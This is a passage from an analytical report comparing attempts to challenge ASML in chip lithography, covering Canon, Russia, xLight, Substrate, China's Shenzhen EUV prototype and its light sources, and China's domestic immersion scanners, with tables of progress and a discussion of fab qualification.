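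Canon's sales suggest that chipmakers agree. In 2017 Canon supplied an FPA-1200NZ2C machine to a Toshiba memory plant and called this significant progress towards mass production (Canon, 2017). Six years later it launched the same model as a commercial product (Canon, *Nanoimprint Lithography Semiconductor Manufacturing System that Covers Diverse Applications*, 2023). *Canon finds first customer for nanoimprint tool* (van Gerven, 2024) reports that the first official sale came in September 2024, to a research consortium in Texas that wanted the machine for prototypes. According to Fortune (2024), Canon had already admitted that it would have to win over customers whose processes were built around EUV. The Texas machine was still Canon's main achievement when Tom's Hardware (2026) listed ASML's challengers in March 2026.

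After 22 years, Canon has a machine that prints fine patterns at customers' sites, but no chipmaker uses it for leading-edge processors in volume. It may find other uses. Liu (2026), in *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV*, describes a company that wants to mass-produce photonic chips, which handle light instead of electrical signals. These usually have far fewer layers than a processor, so overlay and defects matter less. Even for these chips, Liu notes, people in the industry dispute the volumes and yields.

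### Russia's 11.2 nm plan

Russia's programme comes from the Russian Academy of Sciences' Institute for Physics of Microstructures, whose researchers presented the idea in December 2024 and a full roadmap in autumn 2025. The plan, described in Tom's Hardware's *Russia outlines EUV litho chipmaking tool roadmap through 2037*, begins with a machine for 40 nm processes in 2026 and ends with one for processes below 10 nm in 2037. Even if the programme stayed on schedule, it would finish nearly twenty years after TSMC's first 7 nm chips.

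The institute has chosen a wavelength of 11.2 nm, with xenon as the fuel. Xenon keeps the mirrors clean. It was too inefficient for ASML at 13.5 nm, but it emits more strongly near 11 nm. The shorter wavelength should also improve resolution, by 20% according to Nikolay Chkhalo, who leads the work. By the Rayleigh formula, the lines would be about 17% narrower with the same optics.

However, almost nothing made for 13.5 nm would work in the Russian design. The molybdenum and silicon mirrors in ASML's machines reflect only a narrow band of wavelengths, so the design needs mirrors of ruthenium and beryllium. It also needs new masks and probably new resists. Tom's Hardware estimates that developing this supply chain could take a decade or more. Russia would give up the main advantage of starting late, which is that others have already found out what works.

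The first machine is also modest. *Russia outlines its 2037 chipmaking tool roadmap to sideline ASML* (Griffin, 2025) lists an overlay of 10 nm, which Nikon's research scanner had achieved by about 2010. The exposure field is at most 3 by 3 mm, about a hundredth of the area that an ASML scanner exposes, so a 6 cm² AI processor would need at least 67 exposures stitched together for each layer. The planned speed is a little over five wafers an hour. For standard 300 mm wafers, that would require about 7,850 exposures in twelve minutes, or eleven a second including the movements between them. This is hard to believe, and the figure may refer to smaller wafers or partial coverage.

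The institute is still developing its demonstrator, the Alpha-Machine. A post on the industry forum SemiWiki says the machine's xenon source could, after optimisation, turn laser energy into EUV more efficiently than the sources in today's production machines, but this has not yet been measured. A separate Russian start-up wants to write patterns directly with many electron beams at once. It says it could expose a wafer in five to seven minutes, compared with a week or two for older single-beam machines. But TechRadar's *Russian startup claims five-minute wafer production* reports that only the beam source exists and a prototype of the whole machine is about three years away.

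### Light from particle accelerators

xLight wants to replace ASML's tin plasma with a free-electron laser. An accelerator brings electrons almost to the speed of light and sends them through an undulator, a long row of magnets with alternating poles. The magnets make the electrons swing from side to side, and the swinging electrons emit light. This light pushes them into thin bunches. Electrons in a bunch emit in step with one another, so the power rises with the square of their number. The wavelength is:

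wavelength = undulator period × (1 + K²/2) / (2γ²)

Here γ is the electron's total energy divided by its energy at rest, and K measures the strength of the magnets. An electron at one billion electronvolts has a γ of about 1,957. With a period of 3 cm and a K of 2.2, the formula gives a wavelength of 13.4 nm. Doubling the electron's energy cuts the wavelength to a quarter, which is why xLight can propose wavelengths as short as 2 nm. Because the source uses no tin, it produces no debris that would spoil a collector.

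xLight plans to build its laser outside the fab and pipe the light to as many as 16 scanners (xLight, 2026). To give each scanner the 1,000 W that ASML demonstrated in 2026, the laser would have to deliver 16 kW, plus whatever is lost on the way. A single fault could also stop all 16 scanners, so the design needs a good deal of redundancy.

xLight raised $40 million in July 2025, according to van Gerven (2025), in *XLight secures $40M to develop EUV light source*. The US government then awarded it $150 million, which NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* (2026) confirms, and by June 2026 it was in talks to raise another $350 million, as Dina (2026), in *xLight EUV bet*, reports. It has not yet built its first laser. NIST expects the prototype to start work in Albany, New York, in 2028, on existing EUV scanners.

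Those scanners come from ASML, so complete success would make ASML's machines faster, and only if ASML cooperated, but would not create a second scanner maker. *xLight bets on EUV light source, eyes ASML deal* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that xLight was hoping for an agreement. A month later, *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech* (Shilov, 2026) reported that ASML had rejected accelerator technology backed by Elon Musk and said it would stay with its plasma sources. A laser like xLight's would provide the light source for a country that cannot buy ASML's scanners, but that country would still have to develop the mirrors, stages and masks.

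Substrate, a company in San Francisco, is trying to do the work of both ASML and TSMC. It uses an accelerator to make X-rays, prints with them in its own machine and intends to run its own fabs. IO+ reports that Substrate first printed fine patterns repeatedly in early 2024, after its engineers adjusted the air conditioning to stop vibrations. It has since shown its machine at US national laboratories. The company claims to have printed 12 nm features and a pitch of 30 nm, according to *US startup Substrate raises $100M to take on ASML and TSMC* (van Gerven, 2025). That pitch is far finer than immersion DUV can print in one exposure and close to the 26 nm of ASML's standard EUV scanners.

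However, pictures of one printed layer reveal little about overlay, speed or yield, and Substrate has published few technical details. It had about 50 employees, according to heise online's *Chip lithography with X-rays aims to challenge ASML and TSMC*. The company wants to begin large-scale chip production by 2028, according to TrendForce (2025). That leaves it about three years for a stage that took ASML thirteen, and it must also build fabs. Substrate's $100 million is less than ASML charged for a single pre-production scanner in 2010.

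Industry analysts disagree about Substrate. Hutcheson (2025), in *Substrate X-Ray Lithography*, is scathing about the press attention for a start-up with no product on sale. Patel, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool*, think the industry is vulnerable to disruption because chipmakers cling to old habits, such as yellow lighting in rooms that no longer need it. That could explain why established companies overlooked a good idea. But chipmakers' reluctance to change will also make it hard for any new machine to get into their fabs, which is perhaps why Substrate plans to build its own.

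### Money, customers or physics

The table sets these efforts against the finishing lines.

| Effort | Start | Furthest stage reached | Years spent | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikon, EUV | 2001 | Exposed wafers | At least 10 | Abandoned |
| Canon, EUV | 2001 | Exposed small test fields | Unclear | Abandoned |
| Canon, nanoimprint | 2004 | Printed wafers at customers' sites | 22 | No date |
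| Russia, 11.2 nm | 2024 (plan) | Demonstrator in development | 2 | Below 10 nm by 2037 |
| xLight | Before mid-2025 | No light from its own laser yet | Over 1 | Prototype in 2028 |
| Substrate | Before 2024 | Printed test patterns | About 3 or more | Volume production in 2028 |

At least one lithography programme has failed because of the physics. Before immersion lithography, toolmakers tried to move from 193 nm lasers to 157 nm. The change also required new optics, masks, pellicles and resists, all of which proved too difficult, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. Russia and Substrate face the same risk because each has chosen a wavelength for which no industry makes these other parts, and xLight would face it too if it went below 13.5 nm. A new entrant that used ASML's wavelength would avoid most of this risk.

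Selete and Intel both tested Nikon's machine, but no customer would pay for the years of development between a research scanner and a production one. Intel, Samsung and TSMC committed about $6 billion to ASML, more than ten times the total that xLight has raised or is seeking.

Canon, by contrast, kept funding nanoimprint lithography for two decades but still could not get it into volume production of advanced processors, because chipmakers would not accept the method's defects.

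Nikon's EUV program is the closest comparison for a state-backed effort to copy EUV. Nikon was one of the best lithography companies in the world, but it worked on EUV for ten years without producing a machine for sale. Because it then stopped, we don't know how many more years it would have needed. A government willing to fund the work regardless of profit could remove the most likely reason for stopping, but it would find it harder to supply the decades of experience Nikon started with in building scanners that chipmakers used every day.

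## China's EUV prototype and light sources

Unlike Nikon's EUV programme, China's is funded by the state and does not have to make a profit. Its best-known machine is a prototype EUV scanner in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed in December that engineers had finished the prototype early that year. It emitted EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

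The report relies heavily on two anonymous people who knew the project, but later statements are consistent with it. According to Asia Times, the Global Times, a newspaper aligned with the Chinese Communist Party, attacked the report as a sign of Western unease but did not dispute that the prototype existed. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, who chairs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that Chinese EUV machines were in development but gave no timetable.

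### What the prototype can do

The prototype nearly fills a factory floor, while ASML's most advanced machines are about the size of a school bus. The engineers tried and failed to match ASML's dimensions, then built a much larger machine to get more power. A state-backed fab could tolerate the size if the machine exposed wafers quickly and accurately. Reuters gives no figures for the prototype's power, resolution or speed.

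The machine has reached the first milestone, generating EUV light, but may not have reached the second, exposing a wafer. Reuters says only that it had made no working chips, but Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* stated in August 2026 that it had not exposed a wafer either.

AI Futures Project considers the Shenzhen prototype roughly equivalent to the demonstration tools that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, partly because it contains so many foreign parts. But ASML's tools were printing wafers at research centres, though only about four an hour. If the Shenzhen machine has printed none, it is at an earlier stage than they were. ASML told Reuters that it built its first working EUV prototype in 2001.

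The official target for 2028 is also modest. It is to produce working chips, the third finishing line, and a laboratory can make a few of those at a speed and yield too low for any fab.

### Engineers and second-hand parts

Former ASML engineers made the prototype possible, according to Reuters' sources. Some were recently retired engineers born in China, who knew the technology and had fewer professional obligations. In 2019 China began a drive to recruit chip experts working abroad, offering home-purchase subsidies and signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). One recruit received an identity card in a false name, then met former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases in the laboratory.

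People with this knowledge are scarce. AI Futures Project cites a 2021 survey in which seven industry experts rated skilled people as the input China most needed to make chip equipment, about as important as investment, blueprints and access to foreign machines combined.

However, ASML's engineers know only part of the machine. Zeiss employs the people who polish and coat the mirrors, for example, so an ASML engineer might be able to explain how to align a mirror but not know how to make one. Nikkei Asia reports that Huawei has tried to fill such gaps by hiring optics and simulation experts for its research institutes in Germany.

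Huawei coordinates the companies and state institutes in the project, which involves thousands of engineers. Some of its chip staff sleep at work during the week, and it isolates its teams from one another to keep the project secret. This isolation could slow the project, because a scanner's faults often involve several parts at once. ASML and TSMC, by contrast, improved the light source by working as a joint team.

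The engineers got many of the parts second-hand. They salvaged some from older ASML machines and bought others made by ASML's suppliers, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the buyer's identity. The prototype also contains export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart and rebuild components from DUV and EUV machines. A camera at each desk records the work, and anyone who reassembles a component gets a bonus.

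Tom's Hardware Italia (2025) says it is unclear how anyone in China could have copied an EUV scanner, since ASML has never delivered one there. The engineers may never have had a complete scanner to copy. Older DUV machines could have supplied electronics, sensors and motors, but they use lenses instead of mirrors and have a different light source, so the hardest parts must have come from ASML's EUV suppliers or from Chinese institutes.

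US officials suspect that China has had more help. In April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick began questioning ASML's executives about whether an EUV machine had reached China. ASML responded with a document stating that none of its 314 working EUV machines or 26 decommissioned ones was there, according to Asia Times. The company also says it has never shipped an EUV machine to China (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*). US officials had made no evidence public by June, according to DutchNews.nl (2026).

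A complete ASML machine would help engineers copy its parts. Using it to make chips would be harder, because ASML's staff help install and maintain its machines in customers' fabs. heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* argues that an ASML system is worth little without that support.

### From one machine to a hundred

AI Futures Project thinks Chinese chipmakers could want more than 100 EUV machines a year, whereas ASML's early customers wanted only tens. Some of the methods behind the prototype would still work at that scale. Once the recruits have taught others how to time the laser pulses or align the optics, China does not need to hire ASML engineers in proportion to the number of machines it builds. The films of the graduates' work can train new staff, and Huawei can coordinate a larger group of suppliers.

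Salvaging parts would not work on that scale. Even if China obtained all 26 of ASML's decommissioned EUV machines, it would have enough of the scarcest parts for at most 26 scanners. ASML also contractually forbids its core suppliers from selling EUV components to other companies.

A hundred EUV scanners like ASML's would need 900 mirrors between the source and the wafer, nine per machine, in addition to their collectors. They would also use roughly a thousand collectors a year if they ran without a break and each collector lasted about five weeks, as in 2018. Intermediaries might find enough parts for a prototype, but they could hardly supply even the replacement parts for a fleet that size.

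### Laser and discharge sources

Chinese groups have released more figures about light sources than about any other part of an EUV machine. It is unclear whether the Shenzhen prototype uses any of the sources described here. Tom's Hardware mentions separate reports of a Chinese prototype built around a light source from Cymer, ASML's subsidiary. If the Shenzhen machine also used a foreign source, its ability to produce EUV light would be weak evidence that China could make such sources itself.

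Lin Nan, who worked at ASML from 2015 to 2021, leads a group at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics. Reuters describes him as ASML's former head of light source technology, and AI Futures Project describes him as a former ASML research scientist. His group fires a solid-state laser at tin, using a wavelength of one micrometre. ASML uses a carbon-dioxide laser with a wavelength about ten times longer. Lin and his co-authors argue that solid-state lasers could replace carbon-dioxide lasers because they are compact and efficient.

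Lin's source converts 3.42% of the laser's energy into useful EUV light, and Tom's Hardware estimates that a commercial source needs to convert about 5.5%. ASML had reached 6% by 2018, when it used 21.5 kW of laser power on the tin to deliver 250 W of EUV light to the scanner. With the same losses after the plasma, Lin's source would need about 38 kW of laser power to deliver the same 250 W.

Lin's target is also simpler than ASML's, because his group hits solid tin while a production source has to hit 50,000 flying droplets a second. Cymer's droplet sources did not match the efficiency of flat tin until 2015. Lin's group can use Cymer's published work on pre-pulses but would have to adapt the method to a different laser.

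Zhao Yongpeng's group at the Harbin Institute of Technology produces EUV light by heating tin with an electric discharge, which a laser helps to trigger. Asia Times dates this source to 2024. Tom's Hardware reports an output of about 100 W, which ASML's sources in customers' fabs reached in 2014.

The two figures may not measure the same thing. Hutcheson (2025), in *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"*, described China's discharge source as 15-year-old Western technology with a twentieth of the power. That means 12 to 30 W, depending on which ASML source he meant. Zhao's group may have made rapid progress since then, or the 100 W may be burst power, like the 100 W that ASML announced in 2008. It could also be the power at the plasma, before the collector. With losses like ASML's, about 19 W would then reach the scanner, which would fit Hutcheson's estimate.

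Hutcheson accepts that discharge sources are simpler, smaller and more energy-efficient than ASML's laser source, and thinks they make sense for inspection tools. But only one scanner with a discharge source ever reached a customer, imec, in 2011. ASML chose the laser source because it could deliver far more power.

The newest light source comes from Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up that grew out of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University in 2024. In October 2026 it showed a laser-plasma prototype with an output of just over 15 W, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The prototype has reportedly run for 100 hours. The company says that 90% of the components are Chinese, but it is hard to judge its dependence on imports without knowing what the other 10% are. If the laser were foreign, for example, an export ban could make the light source impossible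 to build.

With a 15 W source, ASML's 2018 scanner would expose about 16 wafers an hour by the rough formula used earlier, compared with 140 at full power. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names power and long-term stability as the main obstacles to mass production. Langdao Silex expects mass production in three to five years. ASML's sources took about three years to get from 10 W to 100 W in customers' fabs, and about three more to reach 250 W. If Langdao Silex kept pace with ASML and Cymer, it could reach 100 W in three to five years, but it would have to move faster than they did to reach 250 W. It is also starting from a laboratory prototype, while ASML's 10 W sources were already exposing wafers in fabs.

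### Tsinghua's accelerator

Another Tsinghua group wants to make EUV light with electrons in a ring, a method called steady-state microbunching (SSMB). Like xLight's laser, it relies on tightly packed bunches of electrons, and for EUV each bunch has to be much shorter than 13.5 nm. xLight sends its electrons through a row of magnets once, while in an SSMB ring the same electrons would keep circulating and a laser would keep them bunched. Tom's Hardware puts the ring's circumference at 100 to 150 metres, so each electron would make 2 to 3 million laps a second.

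The ring would replace only the light source, but it would produce no tin debris and could in principle supply far more light than a plasma source. The difficulty is keeping the bunches that short while the electrons circulate. The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Researchers Develop Semiconductor Lithography Equipment Technology... Promoting Localization Amid US Sanctions* recounts September 2023 reports of a lithography factory in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing, that would use the accelerator's light on site. AI Futures Project mentions funding for a test site there, but in August 2026 Tom's Hardware still called SSMB an academic project.

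### Mirrors, stages and masks

Reuters' sources say the Shenzhen prototype lags behind ASML's machines largely because the researchers could not get optics like Zeiss's. The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics found a way to feed EUV light into the prototype's optical system, which made the machine operational in early 2025. The optics still need a lot of refinement. In March 2025 the institute was offering lithography researchers with doctorates "uncapped" salaries and research grants of up to 4 million yuan ($560,000).

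Reuters gives no reflectivity or surface error for these mirrors, so it is unclear how much stronger a source they would need than Zeiss's mirrors do. China also has difficulty making precision optics for older lithography machines. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the country's flagship immersion scanner uses Zeiss lenses made for ASML.

The closest public figure for the stages comes from a DUV machine. In December 2025 SMEE won a government contract for a scanner with a specified overlay of 15 nm, six times as loose as the 2.5 nm of ASML's best immersion scanners. The comparison is rough, because overlay depends on more than the stages and SMEE's machine is for much coarser patterns. An EUV stage is also harder to build because it has to work in a vacuum.

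Reuters' account does not mention masks. The Shenzhen team could test its prototype with a few simple masks, but a fab needs a nearly flawless set for each chip design. The Star quotes Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, as saying that masks, pellicles and resists all have to work smoothly with the scanner. China would have to develop all three alongside the scanner.

| Part | Best public Chinese result | ASML and its suppliers |
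|---|---|---|
| Laser-plasma source | Just over 15 W, prototype (2026) | 600 W in fabs, 1,000 W in development |
| Discharge source | About 100 W, method of measurement unclear | Tried in one scanner, then dropped |
| Conversion efficiency | 3.42%, on solid tin | About 6%, on droplets (2018) |
| Mirrors | Working in the prototype, quality unknown | Just under 70% reflectivity per mirror |
| Overlay | 15 nm, specified for a DUV scanner | 2.5 nm, immersion scanners |
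| Masks | No figure | In volume production since 2019 |

These results come from separate groups, and nobody has shown them working together in one machine. For example, the Harbin source might be too large for the available optics or might contaminate them.

### When China started

Chinese research on EUV is much older than the Shenzhen project. The Changchun institute began working on EUV optics in the 1990s and in 2002 built a laboratory system that demonstrated the principle. In 2008 the state's 02 Special Project, a programme for chipmaking equipment and processes, made EUV a research task and put the Changchun institute in charge of the key technologies. That work passed its official review in 2017. A related project on EUV resists passed in May 2018, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *化学所承担的国家科技重大专项(02专项)极紫外光刻胶项目顺利通过国家验收*. The reviewers checked the resist work against its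 contract targets, which covered materials and laboratory equipment but not use in a fab.

AI Futures Project considers two later starting years: 2015, when the industrial plan Made in China 2025 set domestic EUV as a goal, and around 2021, when Huawei took a central role in China's chip equipment industry. Neither fits very well, because the state had already been funding EUV research for seven years by 2015 and recruiting abroad for two years by 2021.

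The best starting year is 2008 for China's EUV research and 2019 for its attempt to build a production scanner. The recruitment drive began in 2019, and Reuters describes the prototype as the result of a six-year government initiative. A forecast that adds ASML's development time to a Chinese starting year comes out eleven years later if it starts from 2019 instead of 2008.

Counting from 2019, China took about six years to build a machine that emits EUV light. ASML's small group took five, from 2001 to 2006, to finish tools that could expose wafers. ASML had Zeiss's mirrors and the American consortium's results, while the Shenzhen team had former ASML engineers, second-hand parts and the knowledge that EUV works. On the public evidence, the Shenzhen team's advantages have not yet made China faster than ASML was, though a secret project may be further along than outsiders know.

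### Sceptics, optimists and earlier announcements

Ahn directed South Korea's state EUV programme from 2002 to 2012, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Jinho Ahn Bio*. In April 2026 he said that China could demonstrate a single EUV machine but was unlikely to develop one for high-volume manufacturing "within the next decade".

*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) also quotes Ahn as suggesting that China is using the announcements to persuade the United States and its allies that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, adds that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results, and that a prototype can attract funding long before it is useful. Ahn points out that Esol, a South Korean company that makes EUV sources for inspection equipment, could truthfully announce that it had printed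 a pattern with EUV light, but this would mean little for chip production.

These motives could explain the publicity around Langdao Silex, a two-year-old company that needs money. They don't explain the Shenzhen project well, because the government hid it and gave recruits false names. A deliberate leak is possible, but a machine that could not make chips would be poor publicity.

Reuters wrote that the prototype might put China years closer to independence in chips than analysts had assumed, and TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025) took the same view. In April 2025 ASML's chief executive had said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. The prototype was finished or nearly finished by then, but that does not prove him wrong about production. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at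 ASML, told Reuters that a Chinese EUV machine was technically feasible and only the timing was uncertain. He would count it as meaningful progress if the light source were powerful, reliable and clean enough.

Kwon Seok-joon, a professor at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, expects a "Chinese ASML" to emerge within a decade. The headline of TrendForce's *Korean Expert Predicts “Chinese ASML” by 2030* (2026) shortens this to four years, but the article does not support that timeline.

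Past announcements mostly support the sceptics' view. Xinhua's *China approves new lithography machine for chip production* (2018) described a machine that could make 22 nm chips and would later make 10 nm ones. But the machine's deputy chief designer said it had little production capability and was limited to making components for research, according to China Services Info's *New machine raises country's image in photolithography*. Eight years later, ASML's machines still produce every advanced chip made in China, as Tom's Hardware notes.

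The claims about a Huawei EUV machine in Dongguan have held up even less well. In March 2025, Chinese media reported that it would begin trial production that year and full production in 2026. TrendForce was still repeating those dates in March 2026, but no primary source ever confirmed them. In October 2026, Yu described Chinese EUV machines as still in development. Each of these stories probably had some real research behind it, but the production date was wrong or had no basis.

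Leaked reports about China's immersion scanner have held up better. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing a domestic machine and that mass production was planned for 2027 at the earliest. Low-volume production had begun by July 2026. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) cites this as proof that forecasters underestimated China's pace, since AI Futures Project had just predicted commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s. But that forecast was about large-scale commercial use, and the first five or so machines are for testing in fabs. The machines do show that a Chinese lithography project can build machines on schedule, which makes the insiders' date of 2030 for working EUV chips more credible.

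If China makes its first working chips in 2030, as the insiders expect, Kwon's forecast of a "Chinese ASML" would leave about six years to reach volume production. ASML took nine years to get from its first pre-production scanner, in 2010, to the first phones with EUV-made chips, with help from Zeiss, Cymer, TSMC and Samsung. China would therefore have to complete this stage in about two-thirds of the time with weaker suppliers.

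## China's immersion scanners

China started working on immersion scanners long before its EUV prototype. They are much easier to build than EUV scanners because they need no vacuum, curved mirrors or tin plasma. With multi-patterning they can also make 7 nm chips, so a good enough Chinese machine would let SMIC expand production without buying more scanners from ASML. ASML shipped its first immersion scanner in 2004. China started producing its own in low volume in 2026, and Chinese fabs don't yet know how well the machines work.

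### From SMEE to Yuliangsheng

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) was founded in 2002 to build DUV scanners in China. AI Futures Project says that the 863 Program, a state high-technology programme, contracted SMEE to build a dry ArF scanner. This type uses the same 193 nm argon fluoride laser as an immersion scanner but has air under the lens instead of water. SMEE fell well short, and in 2008 the state tried again through the 02 Special Project, which also funded EUV research.

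SMEE sold its first DUV machine in about 2011. The machine used an older krypton fluoride (KrF) laser at 248 nm and brought in about $50 million before SMEE discontinued it for lack of interest. In the same year, SMEE built a prototype of the SSA600, a dry ArF scanner for the 90 nm node. Tom's Hardware says the SSA600 was in mass production by May 2025, while AI Futures Project calls its sales negligible. Both could be true if SMEE can make the machine but hardly anyone wants it. The only machines SMEE has sold steadily use even longer wavelengths, and customers use SMEE's tools mostly for packaging finished chips. In 2025, SMEE moved its packaging-tool business into a separate company, AMIES, to concentrate on scanners for making chips.

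SMEE announced an immersion scanner for the 28 nm node, the SSA800, in 2023. No fab is known to have used one. A claim that the machine was finished appeared online that year but soon disappeared. AI Futures Project attributes the claim to an SMEE shareholder, while Tom's Hardware attributes it to state media. When SMEE won its government contract in December 2025, the model number SSC800/10 revived the rumours. But the contract specified a KrF machine with a resolution of 110 nm, for about $16 million.

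Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company affiliated with Huawei through its parent SiCarrier, took about three years to get an immersion scanner into SMIC, China's leading foundry. SMEE had not done so in 23 years. Yuliangsheng was founded in about 2022, and SMIC was testing its scanner by September 2025. It had reportedly delivered three machines to fabs by the end of that year. The company had former Huawei engineers, money from the Shenzhen government, and a customer that could no longer freely buy from ASML. Three years may be an underestimate, because the team could have started work before the company existed.

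| Type of scanner | ASML's first shipment | Chinese counterpart | Years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| KrF | 1991 | SMEE, 2011 | 20 |
| Dry ArF | 1998 | SMEE's SSA600, prototype in 2011 | 13, but with negligible sales |
| Immersion | 2004 | Yuliangsheng, on test at SMIC in 2025 | 21 |
| Immersion, capable of 7 nm production | 2015 | None demonstrated | At least 11 |

By this count, China was about as far behind with immersion in 2025 as it had been with KrF in 2011. This overstates the gap a little, because Yuliangsheng's scanner is probably better than ASML's first immersion scanner. The Financial Times compared the Chinese machine to the NXT:1950i, which ASML first shipped in 2008 or 2009. That would make the gap 16 or 17 years.

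### The first machines from Aishengna

In July 2026 the tech news outlet The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion scanners, with about five planned for 2026 and roughly 20 for 2027. Reuters then identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. The Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), relies on one anonymous source and corporate records. Aishengna dates from August 2023 and has registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion), and both its shareholders are state-owned. It has absorbed teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng and shares an address with Yuliangsheng.

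The source called this mass production, but ASML delivers about 130 immersion scanners in a typical year. Aishengna's first customers are SMIC, the foundry Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. They will test the machines on a production line, and Tom's Hardware does not expect volume output from them yet. Reuters reported that the deliveries were planned for later in the year, but a day later DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) stated that Aishengna had already delivered all five machines.

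Tom's Hardware reports that many critical components still come from Japan and that late parts are limiting output to about five machines in 2026. Making 20 in 2027 would therefore require either far more Japanese parts or Chinese replacements that do not exist yet. Japan could also restrict the parts. It has controlled exports of 23 categories of advanced chipmaking equipment since July 2023, according to TrendForce.

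Aishengna has no website and has not shown the machine in public. Nobody has published the machine's overlay, throughput or wafer yield, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is ready for production at any node.

### Why a 28 nm scanner may not be fit for 7 nm

Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese machine can print "28nm-class" features in one exposure and reach 7 nm, or in theory 5 nm, with multi-patterning. "28nm" is the name of a node rather than a feature size, since even ASML's best immersion scanners reach only 38 nm in one exposure. If the Chinese lens has the same numerical aperture as ASML's, it could print lines nearly as fine. A scanner for 7 nm production mainly has to be better in ways other than resolution.

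Overlay matters most. Suppose a layer needs lines 20 nm wide and 20 nm apart, and the fab prints every second line in one exposure and the rest in a second. If the second set lands 2.5 nm to one side, the gaps alternate between 17.5 and 22.5 nm. With a 5 nm error, they alternate between 15 and 25 nm, and the closer pairs of wires are more likely to interfere with each other or touch. In a layer that needs only one exposure, a 5 nm error shifts the whole pattern against the layer below but leaves its gaps unchanged. Chipmakers have other ways to multiply lines that depend less on overlay, but these need further exposures to cut the lines in the right places.

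The lens affects overlay too. Every lens distorts the image by a few nanometres in its own way. Two layers still fit together if both have the same distortion, so a fab that adds a Chinese scanner to a row of ASML machines has to match their distortions. Otherwise it must print all the critical layers of a chip on the Chinese machine, and production halts whenever that machine stops. The lens also warms up as light passes through it, which changes its focus and distortion, and a faster machine warms its lens more. China's flagship immersion scanner reportedly uses Zeiss lenses made for ASML, which should make matching easier. But if those lenses come out of old ASML scanners, China has to give up one of those scanners for each machine it builds.

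Slow or unreliable scanners are also a bigger problem at 7 nm, because the densest layers need several exposures each. A scanner that ran at half the speed of ASML's best and was available 60% of the time instead of 95% would process less than a third as many wafers, so twenty of them would replace about six of ASML's. The day after The Information's report, JP Morgan's analysts wrote that making a handful of tools is different from making tools for high-volume manufacturing, which have to maintain their yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs.

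ASML took six or seven years to get from the NXT:1950i, which could make chips down to the 22 nm node with double patterning, to the NXT:1980Di, which was good enough for 7 nm. The 1980Di came out in 2015, and TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018. AI Futures Project expects that a Yuliangsheng scanner produced in 2027 would resemble the 1950i. If so, ASML's history suggests that China would need another six or seven years to develop a scanner good enough for 7 nm and three more to start production with it. China could probably shorten the last three years, because SMIC already makes 7 nm chips on ASML's scanners and knows what its process requires. It is less clear how China would shorten the scanner's development, since its engineers still have to find and remove many small errors in the stages, sensors and lenses.

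### How a fab qualifies a scanner

Before a fab uses a new scanner for chips it will sell, it has to qualify the machine. Its engineers first expose test wafers to check resolution, overlay and speed. Then they match the machine to the scanners already on the line and, if necessary, adjust the masks to how its lens prints. Next they split batches of real wafers, exposing one layer on the new scanner for half of each batch and on an old scanner for the other half. They can compare line widths within days, but they learn how many chips work only when the wafers leave the fab months later. A cautious fab uses the new scanner first for coarse layers, where a small overlay error does little harm, and for critical layers only after the machine has run reliably for months. SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's machine in September 2025 but did not plan to integrate it into production lines until 2027.

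These tests use up time and wafers. If engineers notice a misaligned pattern before etching, they can strip the resist and expose the wafer again. If they notice it afterwards, the fab loses the wafer and all the work already done on it. Chinese fabs that could buy from ASML had no commercial reason to take this risk. A Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that academics, not industrial engineers, had checked the domestic scanners, and that no chipmaker had "ever dared to activate such a machine". Fabs rejected SMEE's scanners because they were unproven, but SMEE needed fabs to use the scanners before it could prove or improve them.

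Export controls have cut SMIC off from new ASML immersion scanners, so any growth in its advanced production will depend heavily on domestic machines. Since the end of 2025, the Chinese government has also required fabs to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. This doesn't seem to guarantee customers for the new scanners, although Tom's Hardware says it does, because a fab could meet the quota with Chinese etching, deposition and cleaning tools and still buy its scanners abroad. That would not be easy, because if scanners made up a quarter of the equipment bill, two-thirds of everything else would have to be Chinese, and in 2025 domestic suppliers had only 35% of the whole market. In lithography they had 18%, mostly in tools for packaging and older chips.

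### The ASML fleet in China

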